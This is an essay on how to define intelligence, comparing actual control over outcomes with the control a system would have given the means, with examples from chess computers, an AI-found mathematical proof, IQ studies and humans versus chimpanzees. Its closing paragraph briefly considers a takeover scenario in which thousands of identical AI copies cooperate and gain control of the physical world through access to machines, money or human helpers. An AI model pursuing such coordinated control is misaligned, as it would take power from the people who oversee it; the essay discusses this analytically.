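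The joke is fair as a point about evidence, since nobody could tell the three apart by watching them. But if an engineer connected Deep Blue to a robot arm, the arm would play good chess, while the same arm attached to a tree would do nothing. Deep Blue and the tree differ in this way even when neither has an arm. So it seems better to define intelligence as the control a system *would* have if it had the means.

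The definition needs a further change to cover a machine that only gives advice. The reader who asked about Deep Blue also imagined a machine that learns what its user wants, works out a nearly ideal plan and explains it. This machine isn't steering towards any outcome of its own, and if the user ignores the plan, nothing happens. To count it as intelligent, we have to drop the requirement that a system pursue its own preferences, and instead ask how well things would go for a user who followed its advice.

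AI systems that do mathematics are in a similar position. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which one of its models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reported that the proof-checking program Lean had accepted the central theorem.

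The next day, the mathematician Kim Morrison (2026) described two proofs of the result in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* Lean had checked one but not the other, which uses "lasagna modules", a tool Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison therefore published an outline of what remained to be checked and invited readers to have their AIs work on it.

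Such proofs are a tiny fraction of all the arguments one could write down, so finding one must give the model an enormous score on K. But the model had little control over wider events. People had developed the tool, OpenAI published the papers, and Morrison was choosing what other AI systems might do next. A definition based on actual control over the future would rank the model below a town mayor, while one based on the control it would have with the right means can rank it much higher.

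So it is important to decide what counts as means. One reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper proposed a rule based on Legg and Hutter's formula. It separates internal resources, such as a larger brain, which affect only which action an agent chooses, from external resources, such as a larger bank account, which affect what its actions can achieve. Under this rule, we should compare agents that have the same external resources and let their internal ones differ. Bribing the person in charge of a puzzle may win you the reward, but it doesn't make you cleverer than someone who couldn't afford the bribe.

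The rule works well for money, but less well for things that help with both choosing and acting. Another reader replied that losing his hands would make him worse at problems that have nothing to do with hands, because he couldn't take notes or easily type a program. A useful test is whether a thing carries out choices or contributes to them. An arm that moves pieces where Deep Blue directs is a means, but it would be doing the thinking if it ran its own chess program. A notebook contributes to choices, so by this test it is part of the thinker, at least while the thinker is using it. Many people will find that odd, although few people object to counting memory chips as part of a computer.

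A harder problem is that different means produce different rankings. Deep Blue beats nearly everyone at chess but would achieve nothing if given a government ministry. A great physicist might do worse than Stalin in Stalin's office and much better in a laboratory. We can therefore rank systems by what they "would control, if given the means" only after choosing a range of means and tasks. MIRI proposed something similar in a note, with a standard set of goals and environments and a penalty for using resources. The note suggested giving more weight to what matters to us, so that skill at science would count for more than skill at abstract painting, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

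The conditional version of the definition handles the counterexamples of Stalin and the idle chess computer. But it measures how well a system chooses when everyone has the same means, instead of how much of the future the system controls.

### Persons, societies and species

Patel still thinks intelligence contributes to power. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. Patel's explanation is that intelligence also benefits other people, because cleverer societies cooperate more, save more and can organise the making of things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks this helped it build a global empire.

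Some of this pattern would appear even if intelligence had no such benefits for others. Suppose each person's power is the sum of their ability and their position, the two are unrelated, and position varies three times as much as ability. The correlation between ability and power among individuals is then only about 0.32. Averaging over a whole country mostly cancels out the differences in position, so even a small difference in average ability between countries shows up clearly. Wealth may also raise test scores, because rich countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that improve them.

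The link between intelligence and power is clearest when comparing species. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky noted that market data on the value of IQ cover only differences among humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund. Whether chimpanzees keep their forests depends largely on what people decide, and no chimpanzee could change that by winning the trust of all the others. But individual ability explains only part of human power. A person alone on the savannah is not very powerful, and people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but far less control over the world. Much of the difference since then comes from accumulated knowledge and large-scale cooperation, which fits Patel's view of power.

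However strong the link between intelligence and power is, it supports a causal claim, not a definition. If intelligence explains why people control the forests and chimpanzees don't, it must be something other than that control, or the explanation would be circular.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI system will outthink the world. A commenter on his essay questions whether machines would need to earn trust as human leaders do, since thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could cooperate from the start. These copies might also combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. They would still need access to machines, money or human helpers, and the commenter accepts that they could gain control of the physical world only if they had the opportunity.
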